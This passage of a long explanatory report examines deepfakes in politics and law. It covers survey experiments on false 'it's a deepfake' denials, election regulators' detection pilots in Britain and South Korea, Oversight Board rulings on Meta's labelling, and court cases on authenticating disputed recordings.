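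Full Fact still couldn't directly verify several other images of the Savile banner. Anderson deleted his post within hours, but many posts calling the Kenyon picture real were still up after the apology.

### Which corroboration is worth most?

The Makerfield apology was so persuasive because it went against Rogers's own interests. Silence is much weaker evidence. Agunwa and Cobbinah call the silence of Opoku Prempeh's camp after the experts' findings "telling", but a campaign may also stay quiet because it wants an awkward story to fade.

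For public events, independent recordings are usually easier to get than admissions, and they are hard to fake consistently. They have to come from different devices, since copies of the same video add no new evidence. Witnesses, ideally with no stake in the answer, can add what a camera missed. GhanaFact's *Mac Manu makes false claim about viral Kufuor video being likely AI-generated* rebutted another denial, about a video of the former Ghanaian president John Kufuor. GhanaFact compared the video with news footage of the meeting, confirmed the remarks with a member of the other participant's team, and ran a detector.

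An original file can reveal cuts and show when it was recorded, and a file cryptographically signed by the camera would be even harder to dispute. But the person who has the original may be a whistleblower who needs to stay anonymous, or a politician who would rather not release it. Litigants also claim that real evidence is deepfaked, but courts can order people to hand over evidence.

Private conversations are the hardest to corroborate, because there is often only one recording and everyone who took part may have a reason to lie. Analysts then have to rely on the voice. Wojciak and anlen describe a team that cloned the voice of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure to compare it with a leaked recording. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. Both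 methods need expertise that few newsrooms have, and cloning a voice also requires samples of the person's real speech.

### Do false denials win back support?

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether these denials work. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. The politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what's true, and another blamed political opponents.

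Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The researchers, citing work in political psychology, call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one, but psychologists more commonly call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

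| False claim | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's hard to know what's true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

Among people who read the transcript in 2021, about 44% opposed the politician when the politician didn't respond, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim. False claims helped the politician much less when people watched video. The comparison is imperfect because the politicians called the video a deepfake but only denied the truth of the written story. Participants may have found a plain denial easier to accept than a claim that somebody had made a fake.

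The liar's dividend may not depend much on AI, either. In a separate text-only experiment, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a simple denial, which politicians could use long before deepfakes existed. The researchers also found that a fact-check could eliminate the dividend.

Newer evidence suggests that video offers less protection than this. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) studied 182 people, mostly students, who were recruited in German. Each watched a real clip of one of two American state legislators slurring their words, and was asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the legislator was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability,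 one legislator averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01.

These gaps are large, but part of the difference may come from the harm an apology does by confirming the misconduct. The researchers' own analysis supports this, since only about a sixth of the gap was linked to a stronger belief that someone had manipulated the video. Grohmann and colleagues' participants couldn't vote for either legislator, and no group saw the clip without a response, the comparison Schiff and colleagues used for video.

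Neither team tested sound without pictures. That leaves out recordings like Thiagarajan's, and audio made up most of the caseload at WITNESS's force.

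## What have platforms and election authorities done with detectors?

The Makerfield pictures and the Thiagarajan recordings were already disputed when experts examined them. Platforms and election authorities check disputed files too, but some also scan huge numbers of undisputed posts, nearly all of which contain no deepfake. The earlier hypothetical tool, which wrongly flags 5% of real files, would raise 150,000 false alarms if it scanned 3 million genuine posts.

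### The UK's election pilot

Britain's Electoral Commission, the independent body that regulates elections and party finance, piloted a deepfake detection system with a Home Office innovation unit in spring 2026. The pilot covered the May 7 elections in England, Scotland and Wales and analysed about 3 million posts. The Commission said at launch that the system would look for deepfake audio and video meant to mislead voters about the electoral process or to depict candidates falsely. The Commission doesn't remove posts itself, but it can ask platforms to do so and can refer material to the police.

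Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, told the Conservative Party's conference that October that the software had flagged 147 posts (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Staff reviewed them and found ten "really quite misleading", which the Commission referred to social media companies or the police. The software flagged about one post in 20,000, and about 7% of its flags led to a referral, or one referral for every 300,000 posts.

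The other 137 flags may have been correct. Rangarajan was describing how misleading the posts were, and an AI-made post, such as an obvious joke about a candidate, may not mislead anyone. His figures don't show how many of the 147 posts were deepfakes. The software had no false positives if all of them were, but 93% of its flags were wrong if only the ten were.

It's also unclear how many of the flags came from deepfake detection. Arizona State University's description of the plans lists a deepfake detector and a separate tool that looks for recurring narratives and coordinated sharing. The small number of flags suggests that a detector didn't judge all 3 million posts on its own. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate would be only 0.005%, about a thousandth of the hypothetical tool's. A search for candidates' names may have narrowed down the posts first, or many of them may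 have been plain text. The Commission may also have set a very high threshold for flagging, which would have let more fakes through.

The figures also don't show how many fakes the pilot missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged posts would not help much, because fakes are so rare. If staff checked 3,000 of those posts and found no fakes, there could still plausibly be as many as 3,000 in the full 3 million. A better test would be to compare the flags with fakes that candidates and journalists had found on their own. If they had found 20 among the scanned posts and the system had flagged eight of those, that would suggest it missed about 60% of fakes.

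In an Opinium poll from the same weeks, 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a politician in the run-up to the elections, Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent. That would be about 16.5 million adults. This is consistent with the ten referrals because one fake can reach millions of people and the question also covered harmless AI pictures. Some respondents may also have mistaken real material for AI.

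The Commission's main aim is speed. Rangarajan wants to tell candidates about a significant deepfake within three hours of it appearing, "because that's the sort of time for it to go viral". Finding out who made a fake usually takes weeks or months, so the Commission concentrates on warning the people affected. He gave the example of a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that appeared to show Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, withdrawing from the race.

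In a case like Connolly's, the candidate can say at once whether the video is real, so nobody needs a detector to judge it. The software only has to find the video quickly. Ball doesn't report how long the pilot took to find its ten posts. Rangarajan doubted that the Commission was the right body for large-scale monitoring and thought others might do it better.

### South Korea's deletion requests

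Since January 2024, South Korean election law has banned realistic AI-generated campaign material during the 90 days before a vote, even if it misleads nobody. Outside that period, campaigners can use such material if they label it. South Korean officials therefore have a legal reason to ask whether a video is AI-made, which makes a detector's result more directly relevant to them than to British officials.

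South Korean police announced a deepfake detection tool in March 2024, a month before a general election. It took five to ten minutes to check a video, according to The Korea Times' *Police develop deepfake detection tool to stamp out AI-driven crimes* (2024). The existing model was trained on Western data, so the developers trained the new one on 5.2 million pieces of data, largely from Koreans. The police estimated that it would judge a video correctly 80% of the time. They planned to use its results to direct investigations rather than as direct evidence, which was sensible given the error rate, and to check election cases with outside experts.

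*Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) describes the three-stage procedure that the National Election Commission (NEC) adopted for the presidential election of June 2025. Human monitors first watched and listened to a video. If they couldn't decide, staff ran it through software, mainly Aegis, a program from the National Forensic Service and an electronics research institute, and cross-checked the result with other models. AI experts then made a judgment.

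Britain's pilot used the opposite order: software selected what people looked at. The Korean order should give the software a higher share of fakes, because monitors have already set aside the videos they recognise as real. But the remaining videos are the ones people can't judge. The software may make more mistakes on those than on an ordinary test set, and the monitors would struggle to notice.

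The table combines the accuracy officials stated for their software with figures from Ahn's *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (2026) and The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

| Election | AI-made posts counted as illegal | Stated accuracy of software |
|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 388 | 80% (police tool) |
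| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | "High accuracy", with no figure (Aegis) |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by May 27 | About 92% (interior ministry's model) |

The count rose 27-fold between the first two elections, but the number of fakes may have risen much less, since the NEC had new software and a special task force in 2025 that may have helped it find more of them. The 10,510 is the number of deletion requests, according to the Asia Business Daily, not the number of detector hits.

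The interior ministry said it had shared the forensic service's detection model with the NEC and that the model had helped officials find and delete more than 10,000 items, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025). But the forensic service itself used the model in only 15 cases in May and June 2025, 13 of which concerned presidential candidates. Those 15 cases covered 60 pieces of evidence, so unless most of the 10,510 posts were copies of a few videos, the service can't have examined more than a small share of them. The ministry didn't say how many posts the NEC had checked by eye and how many with software.

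Some of the posts may also have stayed up. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Rep. Jung Heeyong* that a considerable portion of the illegal election posts officials had found since 2022, including many that didn't involve AI, were still online.

The 92% figure dates from March 2026, when the ministry announced that its model would be used in that year's local elections. The forensic service helped develop both this model and Aegis, and it is unclear whether they are the same software. Ahn quotes the ministry as saying the figure came from "actual validation", but gives no false positive rate and doesn't describe the test files. If the model is 92% accurate on both fake and real files, and 1% of the files it checks are fake, only about one in ten of the files it flags would be fake.

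Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) quotes an NEC official as saying the commission was "increasingly dependent on the detection program" because people couldn't tell many AI videos from real footage. By May 20, the NEC had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts about the 2026 local elections. It had also filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings. Very few of these posts led to a criminal case, in which a court would test the evidence.

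One of the complaints concerned a would-be candidate for district mayor who posted a fake news report that TIME magazine had endorsed him, a claim anyone could have checked with the magazine.

The NEC also gets complaints that it interferes with posts supporters made for fun. Some politicians say that AI lowers the cost of campaigning and that the commission can't realistically police every supporter. Even a perfect detector wouldn't resolve these objections, because they are to the breadth of the ban. It also wouldn't catch fakes shared in private group chats, which the NEC has trouble monitoring. The police are spending 9.1 billion won ($6.2 million) on another detection system, due by December 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Police to develop deepfake detection system* (2025).

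### The vote-rigging call in Iraqi Kurdistan

In October 2024, less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary election, a media outlet linked to the Kurdistan Democratic Party posted a two-minute recording on Facebook. Two men, supposedly the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani of the rival Patriotic Union of Kurdistan, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The post had about 200,000 views.

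The case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its wider recommendations. The Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* gives an unusually detailed account of what Meta's systems did.

Two users reported the post as misinformation, and Meta closed both reports without human review. When one of them appealed, Meta upheld its decision based on a classifier's score. The Board doesn't explain what the classifier estimated, and the score may have had nothing to do with AI. Another system had flagged the post as likely to go viral, but Meta closed that alert too because the post wasn't spreading fast enough.

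Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify and label only still images, and that it did so by reading metadata that AI tools embed in them. For video and audio, it relied on users to declare that they had used AI, which somebody spreading a fake vote-rigging call is unlikely to do.

Meta's staff found three other posts with the same recording, which together had more than 1.5 million views. They consulted a news outlet and one of the outside organisations that advise Meta on content. These reviewers pointed to the stilted conversation, the disjointed background sound and the scores from AI detectors. Meta then labelled the three posts "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real." It did not label the reported post, explaining that labelling every copy might also mislabel posts that debunked the recording.

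Detectors therefore contributed to a human assessment but didn't decide its outcome. The Board doesn't name the tools or give their scores. It also cites no confession or original recording, so it can only say that the clip was probably manipulated.

In Meta's defence, the three labelled posts had more than seven times as many views as the unlabelled one. But the Board doesn't say how many of those views came before the labels.

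In June 2025 the Board ordered Meta to label the remaining post. It called the failure to label every copy "incoherent and unjustifiable" and warned that people might trust unlabelled posts more when they saw labels on others. It recommended that Meta label all posts containing the same manipulated media and show the labels in each user's chosen language. Facebook was available in Sorani Kurdish, but its labels for manipulated media weren't. The Board also urged Meta to invest in technology for finding manipulated audio and video at scale, and asked why a company with its expertise sent such assessments to outsiders.

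Meta accepted parts of this. According to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), staff who apply one of the prominent labels now consider storing the file so that Meta can also label identical copies. Posts that clearly condemn or debunk the fake are exempt. Meta offered its labels in more than 70 languages but didn't promise to cover every language on its platforms.

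Finding copies of a recording is much easier than detecting deepfakes. Once people have judged the recording, software only has to recognise the same file, not estimate whether AI made it. But if the people were wrong, the software will repeat their mistake on every copy.

### What changed at Meta by late 2026?

Meta still couldn't automatically label video or audio when the Oversight Board ruled on another case, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, in March 2026. In June 2025, a Facebook page had posted a video that seemed to show ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it.

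A misinformation classifier sent the Haifa video to fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reviewed it. Meta flags more material than they can review. AFP found that a very similar TikTok video was AI-generated, but Meta extends fact-checkers' ratings only to identical or nearly identical copies, which may be why the Facebook version wasn't rated. Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply the more prominent labels, and nobody had sent them the post. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped, because this one had already flagged the video.

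After the Board asked about the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts behind it for breaking its rules on fake engagement and identity. The evidence of these violations came from how the accounts behaved, which analyzing the video could not have revealed.

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes a Scottish case that also lacked human review. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video that falsely showed a Labour councillor making an offensive remark about refugees. The councillor and another person reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it until the Board raised the case. Meta then decided that the video didn't merit even an AI label. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. Most Board members thought that if the video hadn't been hate speech, it should have carried a label warning that AI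 had been used to deceive.

At the same time, the Board ruled on a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). This change would directly address what went wrong in Scotland.

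The majority also wanted more data on when Meta applies AI labels. That data would be more useful with error rates, but the Board's account of the Kurdish case includes none for Meta's classifiers. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether Meta would do more harm by labelling video automatically or by continuing to wait for users and staff to act.

YouTube introduced a tool in March 2026 to help public figures report fake videos, according to SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy*. People usually know whether they said what a video shows them saying, so their reports can be better evidence than a detector's score. But a politician could report a real video as fake, and YouTube would then have the same problem as fact-checkers who handle such denials.

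### Should software scan everything?

Automatic scanning is attractive mainly because there are too many posts for people to check. At ten seconds each, checking the 3 million posts in the UK pilot would take more than 8,000 hours. Staff could review the 147 flags in a few days at most. Waiting for complaints isn't a reliable alternative, since users reported both the Haifa video and the councillor's, and nobody at Meta looked at either report.

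Platforms may label or remove real posts by mistake. Even a false positive rate of 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the hypothetical tool's, would produce 3,000 wrong flags in 3 million posts. If a platform acted on those flags automatically in the last days of a campaign, it might not correct the mistakes before the vote. A wrong label also gives people a reason to dismiss real material, as the mistaken Community Note did with the photograph from Israel in 2023.

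The Board prefers labels to removal because labels inform users and leave the post up. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of a post it labels, though it may warn people who try to share it. This makes labels a reasonable response to a probable fake. But if a recording of a politician's misconduct is genuine, a label saying that it may have been altered could be enough to let the politician dismiss it as fake.

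Human review reduces these risks, and the UK pilot required it for every potential deepfake. "The technology supports our judgement, it doesn't replace it," Rangarajan told Eichler (2026) in *Fighting the Fakes*. But reviewers add little if they only watch the video that the software analysed and read its score, especially now that people often can't recognise AI footage by eye. They are more useful when they can gather evidence that the software didn't have, by phoning the candidate or looking for the original footage.

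British ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians partly because, they said, there was no failsafe way to tell when AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). This is a serious objection to a law like South Korea's, which requires officials to establish that a post is AI-made. It is a weaker objection to scanning, if the software is used only to select posts for people to check. It also matters less for rules against false statements about voting, because a video falsely announcing that an election has been cancelled breaks those rules whether or not AI made it.

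## How have courts handled detector results?

In the best-known cases, judges have relied on witnesses, file records and their own viewing or listening rather than on a detector's score. A judge who receives a disputed recording usually has to rule on whether it is genuine enough to consider, which side has to prove that, and whether the methods used to test it are reliable.

### What US courts require

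In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers authentication, which means showing that an exhibit is what the party offering it claims. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes the standard as low. A trial judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the exhibit genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. For a recording, testimony from someone who knows the speaker's voice is usually enough. States have their own rules, many of them similar.

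Expert testimony faces a stricter test under Rule 702, so a recording can reach a jury more easily than an expert's opinion that the recording is fake. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert used sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applied those methods reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

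A detector's error rate can change what a court should conclude from its result. Suppose a judge thinks there is a one in ten chance that a recording is fake, and the hypothetical tool described earlier then flags it. With a likelihood ratio of 18, the flag raises that chance to 67%. But if the tool wrongly flags 30% of real recordings from noisy phone lines, instead of 5%, its likelihood ratio for those recordings is 3, and the chance rises to only 25%. A court that knows only the 5% figure would conclude that a noisy phone recording is probably fake when it is probably real.

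### The fabricated witness in Mendones

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, Ariel and Maridol Mendones asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. Their evidence included two videos, exhibits 6A and 6C, in which a woman named Geri Haas seemed to testify. A third video, exhibit 36, appeared to show the real Haas.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared exhibits 6A, 6C and 36. According to the ruling, quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the figures in 6A and 6C differed from the woman in exhibit 36 in accent, rhythm and gestures. They spoke in a monotone, and their mouths didn't match their words. EDRM quotes another passage in which Kolakowski noted that the video looped. In a photograph supposedly from a Ring security camera, the background was black and white but the man in front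 of it was in colour.

The plaintiffs' explanations hurt their case further. At a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't contact them. The metadata for exhibit 6A listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs' account depended on Apple's own AI features, which need iOS 18 and a much newer phone. The mismatch undermined their account but didn't by itself show that AI had made the video, and Kolakowski noted that she was assuming the metadata was accurate.

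The judge dismissed the case on September 9, 2025. She doesn't mention a detector in her quoted reasoning. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to settle whether they were authentic.

The plaintiffs asked Kolakowski to reconsider, arguing that she hadn't proved AI made the video, and she refused on November 6, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*. They had a technical point, since ordinary editing software can also produce a looping picture and poorly synced lips. But she had warned them that she might end the case because they had intentionally submitted false testimony. On that question, the fact that Haas hadn't given the testimony mattered more than which software had produced it.

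Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence committee, called the video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". Kolakowski could recognise it as fake by watching it, and she never had to decide whether the less obvious exhibits were authentic. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would handle a convincing fake.

### Four laboratory reports on the Manipur recordings

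In India, judges asked for technical help and received answers that were hard to reconcile. In 2024, the news site The Wire published leaked recordings that seemed to implicate N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, in the ethnic violence that began in the state in 2023. The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust, which represents one of the communities involved, asked the Supreme Court for a court-supervised investigation.

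The trust commissioned Truth Labs, a private laboratory in Hyderabad, to compare the voice with Singh's. Newsreel Asia reported that Truth Labs used two public videos of Singh as samples, and that a laboratory in Guwahati gave no clear opinion on whether the voice was Singh's. In August 2025 the court asked the National Forensic Sciences University (NFSU) in Gujarat to examine the clips. According to The Wire's *Manipur Tapes*, NFSU found that the clips had been tampered with and were unfit for voice comparison. Supreme Today reported that NFSU also raised the possibility that they were AI-generated. NFSU issued another report in July 2026.

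| Laboratory | What it examined | Main question | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Labs | Leaked audio and two public videos of Singh | Is it the same speaker? | 93% match |
| Guwahati | Leaked audio | Is it the same speaker? | No clear opinion |
| NFSU, October 2025 | Clips that the trust says were the wrong ones | Is the audio authentic, and is it the same speaker? | Tampered or potentially AI-generated; no opinion on the speaker |
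| NFSU, July 2026 | Disputed recordings | Has anyone altered the audio? | Multiple alterations, according to the government |

Truth Labs and NFSU could both be right, because they ran different tests. Voice comparison measures how closely the speech in two recordings matches. Edit detection looks for cuts, joins and processing. AI detection looks for traces of synthesis. If someone had cut passages out of a real recording of Singh, the result would match his voice and show edits. An unedited clone might also match his voice. In the Czech voice examination, two ElevenLabs fakes matched the real speaker.

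The 93% is also hard to interpret. The Wire described it as a match between the clip and Singh's voice samples, with a "high probability" that the voices were the same. Newsreel Asia's *Analysis of Independent Forensic Report on ‘Manipur Tapes’* (2025) instead reported it as 93% certainty that the voice was Singh's. But how similar two voices are isn't the same as the probability that they belong to one person. To judge the strength of the match, the court would need to know how often other men with similar accents reach 93%, and how often clones of Singh's voice do.

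The trust disputed NFSU's October report, saying that officials had sent the laboratory the wrong clips and that NFSU had classified even known samples of Singh's voice, taken from the state broadcaster's original recordings, as "processed/altered". That label may have been accurate, since broadcasters edit and compress their recordings. But if NFSU's method also detects processing in ordinary broadcasts, detecting it in the leaked clips is little evidence that anyone forged them.

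In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India ordered a new examination of the clips. It asked NFSU whether anyone had "modified, edited or tampered" with them and whether the same person spoke in the disputed and admitted recordings (Supreme Court of India, 2026). Neither question was specifically about AI. A laboratory could answer both without testing for synthesis, by finding that a cloned recording was unedited and similar to Singh's voice.

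The Wire's *Biren Singh's Voice Sample* reported that the judges criticised the government's laboratories for delays and unclear findings, and suggested that Singh give a fresh voice sample. The legal journalist Ritu Yadav reported that they also asked whether the whistleblower would hand over the uncut tape. A new sample could improve only the voice comparison. The uncut tape would be more useful because it could show what someone had removed and whether the cuts changed the meaning.

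After NFSU's report of July 30, 2026, the government told the court that the recordings were clearly manipulated, according to Bar and Bench's *Audio clip linking former Manipur CM Biren Singh to Manipur violence*. It asked the judges to reject the petition. The trust's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, cited the Truth Labs result in reply, and the judges gave both sides time to study the six-page report, News Arena India reported. Whether the alterations justify dropping the matter depends on how they changed the recordings. A whistleblower might remove passages that would identify him, which is very different from joining words to invent a confession.

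### The Pikesville principal

On January 17, 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Audio analysis helped clear him, but police used other records to identify a suspect, the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They arrested Darien on April 25 and accused him of making the recording in retaliation against Eiswert.

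According to CBS News, an analyst under contract with the FBI found that the recording contained traces of AI-generated content and background noises that a person had added afterwards for realism. An expert at the University of California, Berkeley, also concluded that someone had manipulated the recording. These findings supported Eiswert's innocence, but they couldn't show who had made the file.

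Detectives subpoenaed Google, AT&T and T-Mobile. The records traced the email account that had sent the recording to an internet address registered to Darien's grandmother, and the account's recovery phone number was registered to Darien, according to FOP Lodge 4's *Pikesville High athletic director used AI to fake racist recording of principal*. Investigators also found that Darien had used the school's network to search for OpenAI tools. The account records connected him to the recording's distribution, but without the audio analysis, they and the searches would have been equally consistent with someone leaking a real recording.

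Darien told detectives he had nothing to do with the recording. Because he later took a plea, no trial tested the analysts' methods. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail in April 2025. Eiswert said in *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025) that his life had changed forever. The arrest came 14 weeks after the recording appeared, too late to prevent that harm. A faster detector score wouldn't necessarily have persuaded people who had already heard the recording.

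### When a party says real evidence may be fake

In *Huang v. Tesla*, the family of a driver who died in a Tesla wanted to question Elon Musk about statements he had supposedly made about the safety of Tesla's Autopilot software. One was a 2016 claim that two Tesla models could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". According to Boing Boing's *Judge deeply troubled by Tesla's claim Elon isn't liable* (2023), Tesla said it could neither admit nor deny that various recordings were authentic, because Musk, like many public figures, was a target of deepfakes.

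Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would make any famous person's public statements immune, Michigan Public (2023) reported. She tentatively ruled that Musk should answer questions for up to three hours, including whether he had made the statements, according to Cyprus Mail's *Elon or deepfake?* (2023). She didn't order a forensic test. This was an inexpensive and sensible answer to an attempt to claim the liar's dividend, since Musk was a better source than any detector on what he had said, and lying under oath is a crime. The same approach wouldn't work if the speaker had died or was willing to lie.

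Capra's April 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarises five rulings from more recent disputes. As he describes them, none depended on a named detector's score.

| Case | Disputed evidence | What the court relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada | Casino and police footage | Statements from the police and a forensic analyst; the judge's own viewing | Claim of tampering rejected |
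| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa | Video of sexual abuse | Circumstantial evidence; nothing to support the claim of fakery | Video allowed |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia | Recorded phone call | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Recording authenticated |
| *United States v. Martinez*, California | Wiretap recordings | The government's ability to authenticate them | Defendant couldn't inspect the equipment |
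| *Matter of M.S.*, New York | Videos that seemed to show child abuse | A party's technical skills; doubts about matching the room | Videos not authenticated |

In the Nevada case, the plaintiff pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage and claimed that someone had inserted words he never said. The casino's analyst vouched for the original files, and the plaintiff had no expert of his own. The Virginia ruling is less reassuring, because a good voice clone can fool even friends and colleagues who know the speaker's voice.

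The New York ruling went furthest in the other direction. By four votes to three, the state's highest court held that recognizable furniture in a real room wasn't enough to prove a video genuine, since forgers build fakes from genuine pictures. The majority also worried that someone who'd had custody of the videos was technically skilled. Judge Singas, dissenting, objected that the majority had effectively required an expert whenever someone alleges a deepfake, with or without evidence. The majority was right that familiar furniture can't rule out a fake, but technical skill shows only that a person could have made one, as almost anyone with a phone now could.

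American federal courts have probably ruled on detectors only rarely, at least partly because they see few deepfake disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in early 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording in their court as a deepfake, and most of those 15 had seen it happen once (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*).

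That is 1.6% of the judges who replied, not the share of exhibits that are fake. The figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged and cases in state courts, where judges handle most family disputes. One survey response described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material led to a person's indictment. The government later dropped the case, and the informant was convicted of obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether AI was involved, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication.

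### Would a detector's score be admissible?

Rule 702 applies when an expert runs a detector and testifies about the result. Furman explains that the rule doesn't clearly cover AI output that reaches court without an expert. An example would be a printout reading "90% likely AI" from a legal assistant who uploaded a recording but knows nothing else about the software. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying essentially the same reliability requirements to such output.

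The May 2026 draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing few errors. Under the accompanying notes, judges should consider whether the training data represents the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side can reproduce the result.

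These questions resemble the conditions that Malinka and colleagues set for using detectors in forensic voice work. Many results from earlier disputes would do badly on these questions, including Pindrop's robocall analysis, which did not include a false positive rate. AI or Not changed its detector after the argument over the burned-child photograph, so an opposing lawyer might not have been able to reproduce the original verdict.

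The draft notes also say that a judge should usually reject a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. That exception matters for detectors because many learn differences that their developers can't identify.

An article from *The Legal Intelligencer*, reproduced in the agenda book, criticizes detectors' percentage scores on related grounds. A traditional examiner who finds that a person probably clicked a link will also consider whether a pop-up opened the page instead. A detector that rates a video 86% likely to be fake typically doesn't indicate whether compression or unusual lighting could explain the score. An expert could test those alternatives before testifying.

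Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, prefers to inspect the phone or computer that supposedly made the file. A real photograph usually sits among others with consistent names, times and system records, and a fabricated threatening message may have no matching entry in the phone's message database. Daniel earns his living from such examinations, but his reasoning is sound, because a forger would have to fake many records consistently. He concedes that the method can fail if someone photographs an AI-generated image on a screen, because the phone will correctly record that it took a new picture.

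### The argument over new rules

Rule 707 deals with AI output that a party openly presents as such. For suspected deepfakes, the committee has drafted a separate Rule 901(c). A party that calls an exhibit a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the exhibit would then have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice on a recording would no longer ordinarily be enough.

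Tesla's argument about Musk would fail at the first step, because the company offered no evidence that any particular recording was fake. It's less clear whether a detector's score would satisfy that step. In September 2026 Capra proposed a list of facts that might satisfy it, including odd metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and glitches in the sound. A detector's score isn't among the eight items that Brinsa lists. If judges accepted scores, a party could try ten detectors and submit only the result that flagged the exhibit. Judges could discourage this by requiring the party to disclose every result.

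The draft would also give AI detection more legal importance than it has now. The existing rule concerns whether an exhibit is genuine, however someone might have faked it. Under Rule 901(c), the stricter standard would apply only if there was evidence of generative AI. If a party found a crude splice made with ordinary software, the lower standard would still apply. Capra defends the narrow wording by arguing that older kinds of fakery are easier to detect and that a broader rule might cover security footage merely sharpened with AI. The committee hasn't settled the point.

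Supporters of a new rule argue that the present standard is too low for fakes that can fool a person's own acquaintances. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who helped propose an early version, said in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that fake evidence is not new, but that more people can now make it, and make it more convincingly, than ever before. Most judges who answered the survey favoured a rule. Capra adds that rulemaking is slow. Even if the committee had published its draft in spring 2026, the rule couldn't have taken effect before December 2028.

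Opponents reply that judges already manage without a new rule. Capra acknowledges that the Iowa court handled an unsupported deepfake claim just as the new rule would require. The law professor Ed Cheng argues that if fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust a video only as much as the person who presents it. In the meantime, he argues, cross-examination and expert witnesses can deal with mistakes. He compares the problem to eyewitness testimony, which jurors also tend to overrate, and notes that courts generally have no special rule for it.

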